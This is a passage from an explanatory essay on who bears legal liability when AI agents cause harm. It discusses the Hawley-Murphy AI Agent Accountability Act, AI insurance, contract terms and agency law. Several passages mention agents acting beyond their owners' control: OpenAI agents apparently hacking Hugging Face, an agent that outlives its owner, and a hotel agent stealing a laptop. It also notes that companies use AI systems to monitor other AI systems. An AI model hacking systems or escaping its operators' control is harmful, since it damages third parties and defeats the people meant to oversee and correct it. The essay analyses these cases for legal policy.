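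Owners would pay for the damage done by agents classed as "Pomeranians" or "pit bulls", and regulators would watch the pit bulls more closely. People would mostly tolerate "foxes", but the researchers want governments to keep "wolves" away from anything dangerous. Weinstock proposes digital "dog tags" that identify an agent's owner and permissions.

The comparison with a dog is useful because a dog clearly has wants of its own, and a judge can make its owner pay for a bite without denying this. It also separates the danger of an animal from the difficulty of finding its owner. A tag solves only the second problem, since it doesn't make the dog any less dangerous.

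The Hugging Face attack, which Harvard Magazine offers as one version of a wolf, looks more like the work of a pit bull that got out of the yard. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which identified them within days and could shut them down. The agent that outlives its owner in Leibo and colleagues' example would be closer to a true wolf. Weinstock would make such an agent liable roughly as a corporation is, with insurance pools or public funds to compensate its victims.

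*Panel* (Keith, 2026) describes a discussion in Washington where one proposal for AI insurance followed the Price-Anderson Act, which provides for insurance against nuclear accidents. Experts replied that the risks of AI are hard to price because the technology changes so fast and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. A firm that insures a thousand houses in different towns doesn't expect them all to burn down at once, but if it insured a thousand businesses that used the same model, a single flaw could lead all of them to file claims in the same week.

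### The Hawley-Murphy bill

US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to reduce the role of intent in hacking cases. They announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make operators liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place for an agent they knew, or had reason to know, was capable of hacking.

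Under the rule for developers, a prosecutor would no longer need to show that anybody meant to break into Hugging Face, only that OpenAI had reason to know what its agents could do and did too little about it. A company that was testing its models' ability to hack could hardly deny knowing that they might be able to. The same will soon be true of most developers, because an agent that is good at programming usually has some ability to hack. The outcome would then depend almost entirely on what counts as a reasonable safeguard.

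Human supervision of AI agents can't mean that a person watches every step. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate hearing that agents do so much, so quickly, that detailed human supervision is often impossible, and that companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

The rule for operators is harder to interpret. In MeriTalk's summary, "recklessly" describes what the agent does. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway, so a court that applied the word to an agent would again have to ask what a program knows. Hawley seems to mean recklessness by people. An earlier MeriTalk article, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, quotes him as wanting to make companies liable for designing agents "in a reckless fashion" and users liable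 for deploying them recklessly.

A serious objection to sending people to prison because they had "reason to know" something is that ordinary negligence is normally a matter for damages. Speakers at the Washington discussion also warned against assuming that a developer has a criminal state of mind whenever its agent breaks the law. Fines and court orders would avoid most of this objection, and the bill would also let federal and state attorneys general go to court to stop dangerous conduct. Congress had not passed the bill when Dickinson Wright wrote about it on 9 November 2026, and President Trump has repeatedly opposed further regulation of AI.

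### Who ends up paying

While legislators discuss making developers liable, Dickinson Wright reports that a large AI provider has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

A term like this can't take away the rights of someone who never agreed to it, so the guest whose laptop disappeared could still sue the company that made the hotel's agent. But if she sued only the hotel and won, the hotel might have no way to recover the money from the maker, even if the maker's faulty design caused the theft. Small firms are likely to accept such terms because they can't negotiate, and they know least about how the agent might fail. The contract would put the cost on the party with the least power to prevent the harm, much as the operators Elish describes took the blame for systems that other people had designed.

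Calling a software agent a tool may also work against its owner. An employer can sometimes escape liability for a driver who takes the company van on a private trip, because the driver was no longer doing the employer's work. But under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, a computer program is only an instrument of the person who uses it. Dickinson Wright infers that a business can't claim its software was acting outside the business's work. In this respect, the hotel may be worse off with a program than with a disobedient porter.

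The Ninth Circuit called the assistant a tool when deciding who counts as "whoever" in a 1986 statute, and it expressly left other questions about AI agents open, so its statement doesn't establish the instrumental view. Courts also make people pay for harm that nobody wanted and that someone else, with a will of their own, caused. For example, a delivery company has to compensate a cyclist when its driver knocks her down on his round. So if a court orders OpenAI to pay for what its agents did, the order won't show whether anybody wanted the attack.
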